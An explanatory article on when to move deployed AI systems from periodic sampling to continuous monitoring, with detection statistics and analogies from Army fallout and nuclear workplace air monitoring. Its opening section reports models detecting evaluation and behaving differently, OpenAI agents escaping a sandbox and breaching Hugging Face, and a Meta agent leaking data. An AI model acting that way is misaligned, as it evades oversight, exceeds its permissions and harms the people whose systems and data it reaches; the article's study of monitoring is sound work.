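# When to Watch Deployed AI Systems Continuously: Triggers, Thresholds and Cumulative Exposure

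## Sampling, continuous monitoring and the question of when to switch

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting data on what it does in use and examining that data for signs of trouble. The system may be a chatbot, a model that ranks loan applications, or an agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by running code and operating other software). Operators look for wrong answers, slow service, attacks, harm to users and breaches of the law. People cannot read everything a widely used system produces, so operators commonly examine a sample at intervals. They must decide when sampling is no longer enough, and what would later justify returning to it. People who work with radiation, earthquakes caused by fluid injection, and vaccines faced this question before AI developers did.

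Developers already test their models before release, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), gives several reasons why those tests cannot replace monitoring. Testers work in controlled settings, while users bring situations that nobody planned for. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so passing a test once guarantees little. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. And a model is usually part of a larger system of tools, filters and servers that standard benchmarks do not measure.

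OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods, and saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI credits the discovery to the deployment being small and monitored. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it favours releasing models step by step, but the failures did come to light in use rather than in testing.

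How much anyone can monitor depends on their position. A developer that runs its own chatbot holds the conversations and can also inspect the model's internal activity. When another company (the deployer) builds a product on the model, the developer may know very little about how people use the product unless the deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. Rao and colleagues take this point from a 2024 index of developers' transparency. The deployer knows its customers and its own application but can see little of the model's training data and workings. It may not even know which AI services its employees use on personal accounts. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy, and there may be no central body able to monitor its use.

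Users see only their own conversations, and they may not report a problem if reporting is a nuisance or they do not know they can. A regulator depends largely on what companies disclose. Participants in NIST's workshops said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and privacy law or promises to business customers can stop even a willing company from sharing its logs. So a harm spread thinly over thousands of people can go unnoticed by all of them, and only whoever holds the records of all their conversations can look for it.

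### Recording everything and watching everything

Periodic sampling means examining part of a system's activity at set intervals, such as a few thousand conversations every Monday. Continuous recording means keeping a record of all activity to examine later. Continuous monitoring means examining all activity as it happens or within minutes, with an alarm that someone must answer.

Continuous recording and continuous monitoring are easily confused because both cover all of the activity, but they differ in detection delay, the time from the start of a problem to the moment the responsible people know of it. A company can have a complete log of a fault and still learn of it a month later from a newspaper. Its engineers can then use the log to work out what happened, but keeping the log did not stop the fault.

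*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides monitoring into six stages: define what to look for, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. Continuous recording goes no further than the observe stage. A record can show that a system's behaviour has changed, but a person or a program still has to judge whether the change is harmful. The review found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating alerts.

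In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A replay makes a monitor look better than it would in live use, because its designers already know what happened. Still, the records contained enough information to give more than a day's warning if a system had examined them promptly.

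Even a system that examines everything can be slow to give warnings. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI had an AI model review about 99.9 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents, roughly 30 minutes after the fact. That is close to continuous monitoring as defined here, but a warning could still reach engineers after they had merged the code.

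No monitoring schedule helps if the evidence does not reveal the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The calculations below assume that a reviewer who reads a harmful conversation will recognise it as harmful, which is optimistic.

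### What NIST asked about cadence

Many organisations that say they monitor continuously do not mean it in the sense above. In computer security, the word has long been used loosely. NIST explained in a 2011 bulletin that "continuous" meant often enough to support decisions about risk, and its glossary entry for *continuous monitoring* refers to "ongoing awareness". *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, applies the term to a set of evaluations that runs at least once a day and again whenever the model or a prompt changes. That routine is sensible, but it is periodic checking with some extra checks added, and a fault could run for most of a day between two checks.

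NIST AI 800-4 is the fullest public account of how unsettled the matter is. NIST's center held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. The center's staff also reviewed the literature, starting from 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings. NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, describes the result as a map of the problems, and the report does not claim to solve them.

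The map has six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure gives steady service
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether the outputs are good and the system transparent
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and policies
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects help people to flourish

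Different measurements do not need to follow the same schedule. An operator can learn about a server failure in seconds, but a chatbot's effect on its users' habits may take months to show. Rao and colleagues note that some measurements of performance need long-term tracking.

The report lists questions about monitoring cadence. Participants asked what the right cadence was and which factors should set it. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule, events, or both, and how to use monitoring data over the long term instead of only after an incident. The report also draws on the literature to ask what should trigger a new evaluation of a model and when evaluators should stop, for instance once a developer has withdrawn the model or released a more powerful one. Participants also said that operators need "deviation thresholds",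 values that would trigger a review or a correction, but that the baseline these require is often missing. The literature search closed in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026, so the report cannot show whether those incidents have helped answer these questions.

The choice between scheduled and event-driven assessment is older than generative AI. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes earlier NIST security guidance that provided for both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators monitor riskier systems more often and in more detail, and that they design monitoring to keep the average time to detection short. It also recommends that they reset their alarm levels at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves the operator to decide how much risk calls for how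 much monitoring.

Monitoring practice has moved ahead of the evidence. Naveed and colleagues found that scheduled checks are more prominent for traditional machine learning, while real-time monitoring dominates for generative AI, where operators want to follow conversations and block bad outputs. But of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and only nine report one in live production. Operators who buy real-time monitoring are therefore often relying on the vendor's claim that it works.

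### The arithmetic of a weekly sample

An invented example shows what sampling can and cannot do. Suppose a company's assistant holds 10 million conversations a week, and in 1 of every 100,000 it does something seriously harmful, such as encouraging a user to stop taking a necessary medicine. That makes about 100 harmful conversations a week. Reviewers read a random sample of 20,000 conversations each week.

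Let *p* be the rate of harmful conversations and *n* the size of the sample. The chance that a single randomly chosen conversation is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them are harmless is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.00001 and *n* = 20,000 this comes to about 0.82, so the reviewers find nothing in roughly 82 percent of weeks, even though about 100 people have a harmful conversation each week. Each harmful conversation has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a reviewer. On average the company finds its first case after five and a half weeks, when about 550 harmful conversations have occurred. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful conversations they read, they find nothing in 90 percent of weeks.

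If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no harmful ones, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it follows from the formula above. The highest rate still compatible with an empty sample at that level of confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3. For a sample of 20,000, the bound is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. An empty sample is therefore compatible with as many as 1,500 harmful conversations that week, fifteen times the actual number.

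| Conversations sampled per week | Harmful ones expected in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none | Harmful conversations a week that an empty sample cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 98% | up to 15,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 82% | up to 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | up to 300 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | up to 100 |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case in a given week, the company would have to examine 300,000 conversations, which would take fifteen weeks at its present pace. Tests before release have the same limit. A set of 10,000 test prompts would produce no case of this behaviour about nine times in ten, even if it resembled real use perfectly.

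Sampling falls short only for behaviour that is both rare and serious, and it works very well for common faults. If the assistant gave a wrong answer in 1 of 50 conversations, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 400 of them, and the company could estimate the rate closely without reading any more. Random samples are also valuable alongside a system that screens everything, because reviewers can use them to find what the screening misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring sends for further review a random 5 percent of the activity that passes its first automatic screen.

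Sampling has a second weakness, which a larger sample may not fix. Many faults come in bursts, after a bad update or during an attack, rather than at the steady rate assumed so far. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Suppose the invented assistant has a fault of the same length on a Wednesday, during which 1 in 1,000 conversations turns harmful. If traffic is spread evenly over the week, about 119,000 conversations take place in those two hours, and about 119 are harmful.

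If the reviewers sample only Monday's conversations, they cannot find the fault, even if they read every conversation held that day. A burst shorter than the interval between checks can begin and end without leaving anything for the next check to find. Continuous recording helps because the company can then sample from the whole week. Even so, a sample of 20,000 would miss all 119 harmful conversations about 79 percent of the time, and when it did include one, the reviewers would learn of the fault days after it had ended.

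### What a rule for switching has to contain

Continuous monitoring would shorten the delay, but it is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a finding by Anthropic that an early system of real-time classifiers could add over 20 percent to the cost of running a model. Continuous monitoring also requires attention from reviewers, who have little to spare. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic get through roughly thirty summaries of coding-agent activity a week. When the behaviour in question is rare, reviewers spend most of their attention on false alarms. Continuous monitoring also reduces the privacy of users, nearly all of whom have done nothing to warrant a closer look.

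An operator that does not want to monitor all its systems continuously needs a rule for when to do so. The first part of the rule is a trigger, an event or measurement, specified in writing beforehand, that changes how closely the operator watches. If the trigger depends on a measured quantity, the threshold is the value at which it fires. The invented company might decide to screen all conversations if a weekly sample contains two or more harmful ones.

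The choice of threshold sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the trigger fires when nothing has changed. At the assistant's usual rate of harm, a threshold of two cases fires by chance in a little under 2 percent of weeks, which adds up to a 60 percent chance of at least one false alarm over a year. Vaccine researchers use sequential tests to deal with this problem of repeated looking. The same threshold would catch a tenfold rise in harmful conversations in its first week about 59 percent of the time, but a doubling only 6 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to a single case raises those figures to 86 and 33 percent, but it also causes a false alarm in 18 percent of weeks. With a sample this small, no threshold both detects increases reliably and keeps false alarms rare, and the company can do better on both only by examining more conversations.

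An operator also needs a stand-down rule, which states the condition under which closer watching stops. Without one, the operator will either keep the extra monitoring forever or drop it on seeing what it costs. By the rule of three, the company needs 300,000 conversations without a case to claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate has fallen below 1 in 100,000. Collecting them would take fifteen weeks with sampling, but only about five hours if the company examines every conversation. Those five hours wouldn't cover the weekend or next month's update, so a sound stand-down rule would also require a minimum period of monitoring.

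Thresholds on a weekly rate can miss harm that accumulates while the rate stays constant. If the assistant's behaviour never changes, a trigger that detects change should never fire, apart from false alarms, but after a year the assistant will have held 520 million conversations, about 5,200 of which will have done harm. Cumulative exposure is the running total of contact with a hazard, measured, for example, in radiation dose, vaccine doses given, hours of conversation or actions taken by agents. An operator can set a trigger on that total as well as on the rate, either for all users together or for one person who has spent hundreds of hours with the assistant.

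A trigger can also come from outside the traffic. Some AI developers have defined capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A developer that finds such an ability in testing can screen all conversations from the day of release, before any harmful ones have been observed.

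## Military radiation monitoring: a written rule for going from periodic to continuous

*Nuclear Contamination Avoidance* (FM 3-3-1), a U.S. Army field manual from September 1994, sets a monitoring rule for soldiers in the path of nuclear fallout, the radioactive dust that settles downwind of a nuclear explosion. A unit checks for radiation once an hour, switches to continuous monitoring when certain events occur, and returns to hourly checks when the radiation has died down. The Army also kept a running total of the radiation each unit had absorbed.

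Both the rule and the running total use the centigray (cGy), a unit of absorbed radiation. A soldier's meter shows the dose rate in cGy per hour, and the dose is that rate added up over time. For scale, the U.S. Army's *Multiservice Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Contamination* (FM 3-11.3, 2006) puts the threshold for acute effects at 50 cGy and the dose that kills half of those exposed within weeks at 450 cGy.

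The 2006 manual replaced the 1994 one, and neither is in force today. The 2024 *Doctrine Update* from the U.S. Army Maneuver Support Center of Excellence lists neither. In its list, a 2017 technical manual (TM 3-11.32, amended in 2022) covers warning, reporting and hazard prediction, and a 2021 publication (ATP 3-11.37) covers reconnaissance and surveillance. The list describes each publication's scope but gives no thresholds, so it does not show whether the Army kept the numbers below. The numbers are useful here as a complete example of a written rule, not as current instructions.

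### Five reasons to watch more closely

Hourly readings begin after the first use of nuclear weapons in the theater of war. They also begin on orders from higher headquarters, or when a unit loses contact with headquarters and can no longer count on a warning. One meter is enough, even if the unit owns several. The unit then changes to continuous monitoring if any of four things happens:

- someone sees, hears or reports a nuclear explosion in its area of operations
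- a fallout warning arrives and the unit lies inside the predicted area
- an hourly reading shows 1 cGy per hour
- the unit's commander orders it

Movement is a fifth reason, although the 1994 manual covers it under a separate heading. The manual uses "monitoring" to mean taking readings in one place. A moving unit carries out radiological reconnaissance instead, measuring as it goes to find contaminated ground before its main body enters. An hourly check would be little use on the road, because a column travelling at 20 kilometers an hour would cover 20 kilometers between readings.

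Only one of these five triggers is a measurement of radiation, and it is usually the slowest. If fallout arrives just after an hourly check and quickly builds up to 100 cGy per hour, soldiers in the open could absorb nearly 100 cGy before anyone looks at the meter again. The other triggers let a unit start monitoring continuously before there is anything to measure.

An explosion gives the earliest notice, because fallout takes time to drift downwind. Soldiers can use that time to cover food and water, shut off ventilation that has no dust filter, and get into shelters. A fallout warning reaches units that neither saw nor heard the explosion. The Army drew the predicted area to include all the ground that fallout might reach, so many of the units inside it would receive none. This produces many false alarms, but each one requires little more than a soldier's time with a meter.

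The commander's order covers dangers that nobody can list in advance. The manual's best example is rain, which can wash radioactive particles out of a cloud and concentrate them in small areas, even after an explosion high in the air that would normally leave little fallout. The Army had no satisfactory way to predict where this would happen, so it advised commanders to order continuous monitoring when such rain was forecast or began to fall.

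The hourly reading is still needed because every other trigger can fail. An explosion may go unreported, or the wind may carry fallout outside the predicted area. The reading then limits the detection delay to about an hour, which protects poorly against intense fallout but adequately against a slow build-up.

### What the soldier with the meter does

"Continuous" refers more to how the soldier watches the meter than to how often readings are written down. While fallout is arriving, the soldier watches the meter and records a reading every 15 minutes. After the rate has peaked, every 30 minutes is enough. When the meter first shows 1 cGy per hour, the soldier notes the time, immediately takes shelter and informs the unit's defense team, which warns everyone else.

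In an example from the 1994 manual, a soldier takes the early readings outside, at least 10 meters from anything that might block radiation, and goes into a shelter when the fallout arrives. Once the rate has peaked, he takes one reading inside and another outside within three minutes. The readings are 20 cGy per hour inside and 250 outside, a ratio of 12.5. He can then stay under cover and multiply each indoor reading by 12.5 to estimate the rate outside.

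This correction matters because the Army set its threshold for the rate in the open, and a threshold is only usable if everyone knows where to measure. In this shelter, a seemingly low indoor reading of 0.5 cGy per hour would mean more than 6 cGy per hour outside.

Under the Army's rules, units monitor radiation closely but report only the few readings that could change a decision. A unit automatically reports the arrival of fallout and the peak rate, and its headquarters may ask for special reports, for instance when the rate exceeds a certain level. Units don't report each rise and fall unless asked, because the messages would clog the radio channels and headquarters can calculate the decline from the peak. Intermediate headquarters may drop a report of fallout that others have already reported, but must pass on peak readings without delay.

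### When the watch ends

A unit returns to hourly readings when the outside dose rate falls below 1 cGy per hour or when it is ordered to. A moving unit monitors continuously at any dose rate, because the ground ahead may be contaminated even if its current position is clean.

Continuous monitoring therefore starts and stops at the same value. Using a single threshold would be a mistake in many systems, because a measurement hovering near it would switch the monitoring on and off repeatedly. This is less of a problem with fallout, because its radiation weakens steadily once it has all landed. The unit also continues its hourly checks, so it would notice if another explosion pushed the rate back up.

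The rule has a gap for units that start continuous monitoring after a warning but then receive no fallout. Their dose rate cannot fall below 1 cGy per hour because it never reached that level, so only an order can end the monitoring. The Army set no minimum or maximum period for this case, which must have been common because the fallout predictions were generous.

### Keeping count of the dose

The dose rate shows how dangerous a place is now, but not how much more radiation a particular group of soldiers can take. For that the Army used operational exposure guidance, the maximum dose that a commander allows a given unit to receive in a given operation. The Army considered it meaningless to set a single figure for all units throughout a campaign. A further 20 cGy might do no visible harm to a previously unexposed unit but cause casualties in one that had already absorbed a large dose.

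Each unit uses its guidance to work out a turn-back dose. If the soldiers' dosimeters, which add up the radiation received, reach that dose while the dose rate is still rising, the soldiers leave at once by the route they came in on. If the rate is falling, the commander may continue through the area, since the unit has probably passed the most intense radiation.

To set the guidance, a commander needs each unit's exposure history, which the Army summarized as a radiation exposure status (RES) with four categories. The commander also chooses how much risk to accept. In the 1994 manual, "negligible" risk means no casualties and vomiting or similar effects in at most 2.5 percent of the troops. "Moderate" risk allows such effects in up to 5 percent and generally no casualties, while "emergency" risk allows up to 5 percent casualties and is meant only for disasters. For a fresh unit, the corresponding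 doses are 50, 70 and 150 cGy.

If the staff know only a unit's category, they assume that a RES-1 unit has already had 40 cGy and a RES-2 unit 110 cGy. Subtracting those figures from the limits gives the dose each unit has left:

| Status | Dose so far (cGy) | Left at negligible risk | Left at moderate risk | Left at emergency risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RES-0 | none | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| RES-1 | up to 70 | 10 | 30 | 110 |
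| RES-2 | over 70, up to 150 | none | none | 40 |
| RES-3 | over 150 | none | none | none |

A commander who can choose between companies will therefore send a RES-0 company across contaminated ground and keep a RES-2 company away from it. If only a RES-1 company is available and the commander will accept moderate risk, the guidance for that operation is 30 cGy. When the staff know the unit's actual total dose, they calculate the guidance by subtracting that total instead of the assumed average. They then compare the guidance with the dose they expect on the route.

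### Two missions at a crossroads

An invented case shows how the rate and the total work together. Suppose that the dose rate at a crossroads is 100 cGy per hour one hour after an explosion. A platoon with no earlier exposure has to hold the crossroads, without shelter, from the fourth hour to the eighth. Under the standard decay rule, the rate *t* hours after the explosion is

*R*(*t*) = 100 × *t*^−1.2.

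This gives about 19 cGy per hour when the platoon arrives and 8 when it leaves. Because the rate keeps changing, the dose is the area under the curve between those times:

dose = (100/0.2) × (4^−0.2 − 8^−0.2) = 500 × (0.758 − 0.660) ≈ 49 cGy.

Multiplying the rate on arrival by four hours would have given 76 cGy, overestimating the dose by more than half. The platoon is now RES-1 and has received almost all of the 50 cGy that counts as negligible risk. If the mission could have waited until the eighth hour, the platoon would have received only 26 cGy in four hours at the crossroads. Foxholes that let through a tenth of the radiation would have cut the original dose to 5 cGy.

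Suppose the platoon's next mission would add another 49 cGy, for a total of 98. That would move the platoon to RES-2 and exceed the moderate-risk limit of 70, so the commander would have to accept emergency risk or send someone else. Staff who knew only the platoon's current category, RES-1, would have assumed a past dose of 40 cGy and allowed it 30 more at moderate risk, when it had only 21 left.

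The rate at the crossroads drops below 1 cGy per hour about 46 hours after the explosion, and a unit there can then go back to hourly readings. A fresh platoon that arrived then and stayed in the open for a week would still absorb about 61 cGy, which is more than the negligible-risk limit. Only the running total would show this, because the rate would never be high enough to trigger continuous monitoring.

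The U.S. Army later changed the numbers. In its 2006 manual, RES-1 ends at 75 cGy and RES-2 at 125, and the three risk limits are 75, 100 and 125. The platoon's 98 cGy still puts it in RES-2, but the same two missions now count as moderate risk instead of emergency risk. The manual also redefined the risk levels by the share of soldiers whose performance would suffer, so the old and new labels are not strictly comparable. A fixed limit reflects a judgement about acceptable harm as well as a fact about radiation.

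The 2006 version also divided RES-1 into five bands and attached actions to them. A unit starts periodic monitoring at an accumulated dose of 0.05 cGy. From 0.5 cGy it begins a radiation survey and ranks its tasks by importance, and above 10 cGy it carries out only critical tasks, such as saving lives. The lower bands reach down to the range of civilian occupational limits. The bands make accumulated dose a trigger regardless of the dose rate.

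The Army could also lower a unit's status after three months at normal background levels if dosimeters showed that its exposure had accumulated slowly, at under 5 cGy a day. Without individual records, the wait was six months, and the unit could improve by one category only once.

### Averages and forecasts

The running total is kept for a unit, so it can miss dangerous doses to individual soldiers. The Army kept its records by platoon because a platoon's soldiers usually stay close together. In 2006, the U.S. Army described the usual arrangement as two dosimeters per squad, with the platoon's average standing for every soldier in it. Suppose that 24 members of a platoon of 30 stay under cover and receive 20 cGy each, while six repair a vehicle outside and receive 200 cGy each. The average is 56 cGy, so the platoon is rated RES-1 and fit for further missions, although six of its members are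 well past the threshold for RES-3.

The 2006 manual offers a partial remedy for this problem. Medical officers may adjust a unit's status to match the most common status among its members, and the unit should replace anyone who is more than one category worse. Replacement would remove the six mechanics only if they had been wearing dosimeters. Dosimeters are also imprecise. The 1994 manual gives the accuracy of one standard model as plus or minus 30 percent, so a reading of 98 cGy could mean an actual dose of about 69 to 127 cGy, a range that overlaps three categories on the 2006 scale.

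Dose forecasts depend on the decay rule, whose exponent of 1.2 is an average. The Army expected the exponent to vary from about 0.2 to 2.0 across fallout patterns. If it were 0.9 at the crossroads, the platoon would receive 82 cGy instead of 49 on its first mission and become RES-2 immediately. The dose rate would take about a week, instead of two days, to fall below the threshold.

Units could correct the exponent by taking repeated readings at the same spot, but the Army let them rely on the resulting forecast for only three times as long as the period of measurement. Readings taken from the fourth hour to the eighth supported predictions up to the twentieth hour, and staff marked that time on the map as a "do-not-use-after" date. At the crossroads, a unit would have to keep taking readings until about the fifteenth hour before it could rely on a prediction that continuous monitoring would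 end at the forty-sixth.

A second explosion makes forecasting even harder, because the two layers of fallout have different ages and may decay at different rates. If staff know when each explosion happened and have enough readings, they can separate the layers and add up the forecasts. Otherwise they forecast by extending a straight line through the two latest readings on logarithmic graph paper, and redraw it as new readings arrive. In one of the manual's exercises, the forecast for 27 hours after the latest explosion starts at 7.5 cGy per hour. Later readings raise it to 11.8 and then to 15.5, about twice the first forecast. A commander who relied on the first forecast to plan a long stay would have exposed the troops to far more radiation than intended.

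The rule also assumes that the radiation comes from fallout. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion near the ground can make the soil radioactive, and that radiation follows a different decay curve, which depends on the elements in the ground. The Army told units near a damaged nuclear plant to start continuous monitoring immediately, but their ordinary meters could not detect alpha particles, which are dangerous when people inhale the material that emits them. Soldiers there needed masks and specialist teams with different instruments, however often they read their own meters.

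## Air monitoring in nuclear workplaces: matching the watch to the possible dose

An army unit checks for radiation once an hour until an event or a reading gives it reason to monitor continuously. In nuclear workplaces such as fuel factories and research laboratories, radioactive dust or vapor can escape into the air. Operators mostly decide before work starts how closely to monitor the air, by estimating how much radioactive material a worker could inhale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian users of nuclear material in the US, advises these operators in Regulatory Guide 8.25, *Air Sampling in the Workplace* (1992).

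The guide describes methods that the NRC accepts, but an operator may use others that meet the same regulations. It does not apply to nuclear reactors, because the NRC was already satisfied with air sampling there.

### Turning concentration and time into one total

The annual limit on intake (ALI) is the amount of a radioactive substance that would give an adult worker the maximum permitted dose for a year. The ALI differs between substances because some do far more damage than others. For many substances it corresponds to 5 rem, the yearly limit for the whole body (a rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for biological effect). For others, the limit for a single organ is reached first. The calculation includes the dose the substance will deliver over the next 50 years, because material in the lungs can continue to expose a worker who has left the contaminated room.

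The derived air concentration (DAC) converts the ALI into a level in the air. A person doing light work breathes about 1.2 cubic meters of air an hour, or 2,400 cubic meters in a working year of 2,000 hours, so

DAC = ALI / 2,400 cubic meters.

Someone who breathes air at 1 DAC for a working year therefore takes in one ALI. An hour at 1 DAC is one DAC-hour, and so is half an hour at 2 DAC or ten hours at 0.1 DAC. One ALI corresponds to 2,000 DAC-hours.

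Suppose that in one week a worker spends 30 hours in air at 0.05 DAC, nine hours at 0.5 DAC and one hour at 6 DAC. Her total is 1.5 + 4.5 + 6 = 12 DAC-hours, half of it from the one hour at 6 DAC. Each DAC allows for how dangerous its substance is, so she can add DAC-hours from different substances to the same total.

Adding exposures in this way assumes that harm depends on the total and not on how fast it builds up. The NRC relies on a model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. In a rule proposed in July 2026, it kept that model as the best available but acknowledged that researchers cannot reliably separate the effect of very low doses from the ordinary rate of cancer.

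### From no sampling to continuous monitoring

To decide whether to sample the air, an operator starts with the amount of loose radioactive material it handles in a year. Under the NRC's rule of thumb, a worker is unlikely to take in more than a millionth of that amount. If the operator handles less than 10,000 ALIs in a year, a worker is unlikely to take in more than about 0.01 ALI, or 20 DAC-hours, and air sampling is generally unnecessary. Material counts again each time the operator uses it, so 500 ALIs used 30 times count as 15,000.

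Above that amount, the operator estimates each worker's yearly intake and the concentration in the air, preferably from past measurements. A new workplace has none, so its operator works from the quantity and type of material, how easily it escapes and how well it is enclosed. Hickey, Stoetzel and colleagues (1993), in *Air Sampling in the Workplace*, a technical companion with the same title as the guide, describe how to do this. The estimates then lead to the NRC's recommendations, shown here with their equivalents in DAC-hours:

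| What the operator expects | In DAC-hours | What the NRC recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Intake below 0.1 ALI a year, air below 0.01 DAC | under 20 a year | Generally no sampling, perhaps a monthly or quarterly check |
| Intake below 0.1 ALI a year, air above 0.01 DAC | up to 200 a year | Occasional samples at the low end; continuous sampling if the air is likely to average over 0.1 DAC for 40 hours or longer |
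| Intake above 0.1 ALI a year | over 200 a year | Measurement of workers' intake, which the law requires |
| Intake above 0.1 ALI a year, air above 0.3 DAC | over 12 a week | Proof that samplers measure the air workers breathe, if dose records depend on them |
| Air above 1 DAC | possibly over 40 a week | Results before work resumes the next day |
| Air above 5 DAC | possibly over 40 a day | Continuous air monitoring |

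The occasional samples are called grab samples, and each covers only part of the working time. For a continuous process, the NRC generally accepts weekly grab samples, or monthly or quarterly ones where the average airborne concentration is below a few percent of the DAC.

In continuous sampling, a pump draws air through a filter during all working hours, and staff usually change the filter once a week. This is continuous recording, but nobody knows what the filter has caught until a laboratory measures it. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which has its own radiation rules for its nuclear sites, makes the same distinction. In its guide to air monitoring, DOE notes that collecting samples to analyze later is also called "retrospective air monitoring".

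A full-time worker breathing air at 0.1 DAC would accumulate 200 DAC-hours in a year, a tenth of the ALI. Above that level, federal regulation 10 CFR 20.1502 requires employers to monitor an adult's intake, according to *Surveys and Monitoring* in the eCFR, the government's online code. They can sample the air or use bioassay, which measures radioactive material in the body or in urine. For minors and women who have declared a pregnancy, the requirement starts at an expected dose of 0.1 rem, which equals 40 DAC-hours for a substance whose ALI corresponds to 5 rem.

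At 1 DAC, a worker accumulates 40 DAC-hours in a 40-hour week and reaches the annual limit after 50 such weeks. At that concentration, the NRC wants staff to analyze samples daily. Where people work in shifts, results should arrive before the next shift ends, preferably in its first half. For unusual jobs, staff should try to get results within an hour. At 5 DAC, a worker accumulates 40 DAC-hours in one eight-hour day, and a result the next morning comes too late to reduce that day's exposure.

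The NRC's thresholds all limit how much a worker can inhale between one result and the next, although the NRC does not explain them this way. A worker can accumulate at most 40 DAC-hours unnoticed, either with weekly filters and air below 1 DAC or with daily filters and air below 5 DAC. Under the proportional model, 40 DAC-hours in a day do no more harm than 40 in a year, but they leave much less time to intervene. The size of the possible dose determines whether to monitor, while the acceptable detection delay depends on how fast that dose could arrive.

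### What could happen, not what has been measured

The NRC recommends continuous air monitoring wherever accidents could cause intakes above 40 DAC-hours in a day, even if the air has never been contaminated. In some laboratories, for example, staff handle plutonium powder through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box. Ten years of clean filters would show that the box works, but one torn glove could still release enough powder to exceed the threshold within minutes. The clean record also doesn't show that releases are very rare, since by the rule of three, 500 weeks without a release are compatible with one about every three years.

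The NRC uses a different test for warning signs. An operator must post a room as an "airborne radioactivity area" if the concentration exceeds the DAC or a worker there would receive more than 12 DAC-hours in a week. The NRC tells operators not to base signs on unlikely accidents, so the plutonium laboratory may need a continuous monitor to detect an accident but no sign. This is sensible because the sign describes the air that workers should expect on an ordinary day.

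The eCFR's *Air monitoring* (10 CFR 835.403) sets separate requirements for routine and real-time monitoring at DOE sites. Sites must monitor the air wherever someone is likely to receive 40 or more DAC-hours in a year, or as necessary to assess the hazard where workers have been told to wear respirators. They must also monitor in real time, as necessary, to warn of concentrations that call for immediate action to stop people inhaling the material. A laboratory with an expected exposure of five DAC-hours a year could therefore need an alarm but no routine monitoring. DOE's threshold for routine monitoring is a fifth of the 200 DAC-hours at which the NRC starts to require measurement of an adult's intake. The comparison is approximate because the eCFR's *Concentrations of radioactive material in air* requires DOE sites to use DOE's own DAC values.

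DOE sets no numeric threshold for real-time warning, so each site has to decide which concentrations would call for immediate action. The NRC gives a number but leaves the operator's radiation safety officer to decide, using professional judgement, how probable an accident must be before it counts, so two competent officers could reach different answers about the same room.

When estimating possible intake, the NRC lets an operator with a respiratory protection program count only the material that would get through the mask. If a mask cuts the amount inhaled by a factor of 50, an accident that would otherwise cause an intake of 1,000 DAC-hours counts as 20, which is below the threshold for continuous monitoring. This is reasonable if the mask fits, but a worker whose mask leaks loses both its protection and the warning a continuous monitor would give. Federal regulations still require air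 sampling when operators use respirators to limit intake.

The guide has no separate rule for when to reduce or stop monitoring. Operators must review their radiation protection programs at least once a year. For air sampling, the NRC recommends that they check whether they sampled too much or too little and whether their intake estimates were accurate. Good results can justify reducing routine sampling but cannot by themselves justify removing a monitor installed because of a possible accident. To justify that, the operator would have to reduce the possible exposure, for example by keeping less material in the room or enclosing it better.

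### Setting an alarm by the false alarms people will tolerate

A typical continuous air monitor draws air through a filter while a detector beside it counts the radiation from the material the filter catches. The count rises as material builds up, so an operator can set the alarm to a total as well as to a concentration. According to DOE, the setting usually corresponds to a concentration averaged over time, such as a number of DAC-hours. An alarm set to eight DAC-hours would sound after eight hours at 1 DAC or 24 minutes at 20 DAC.

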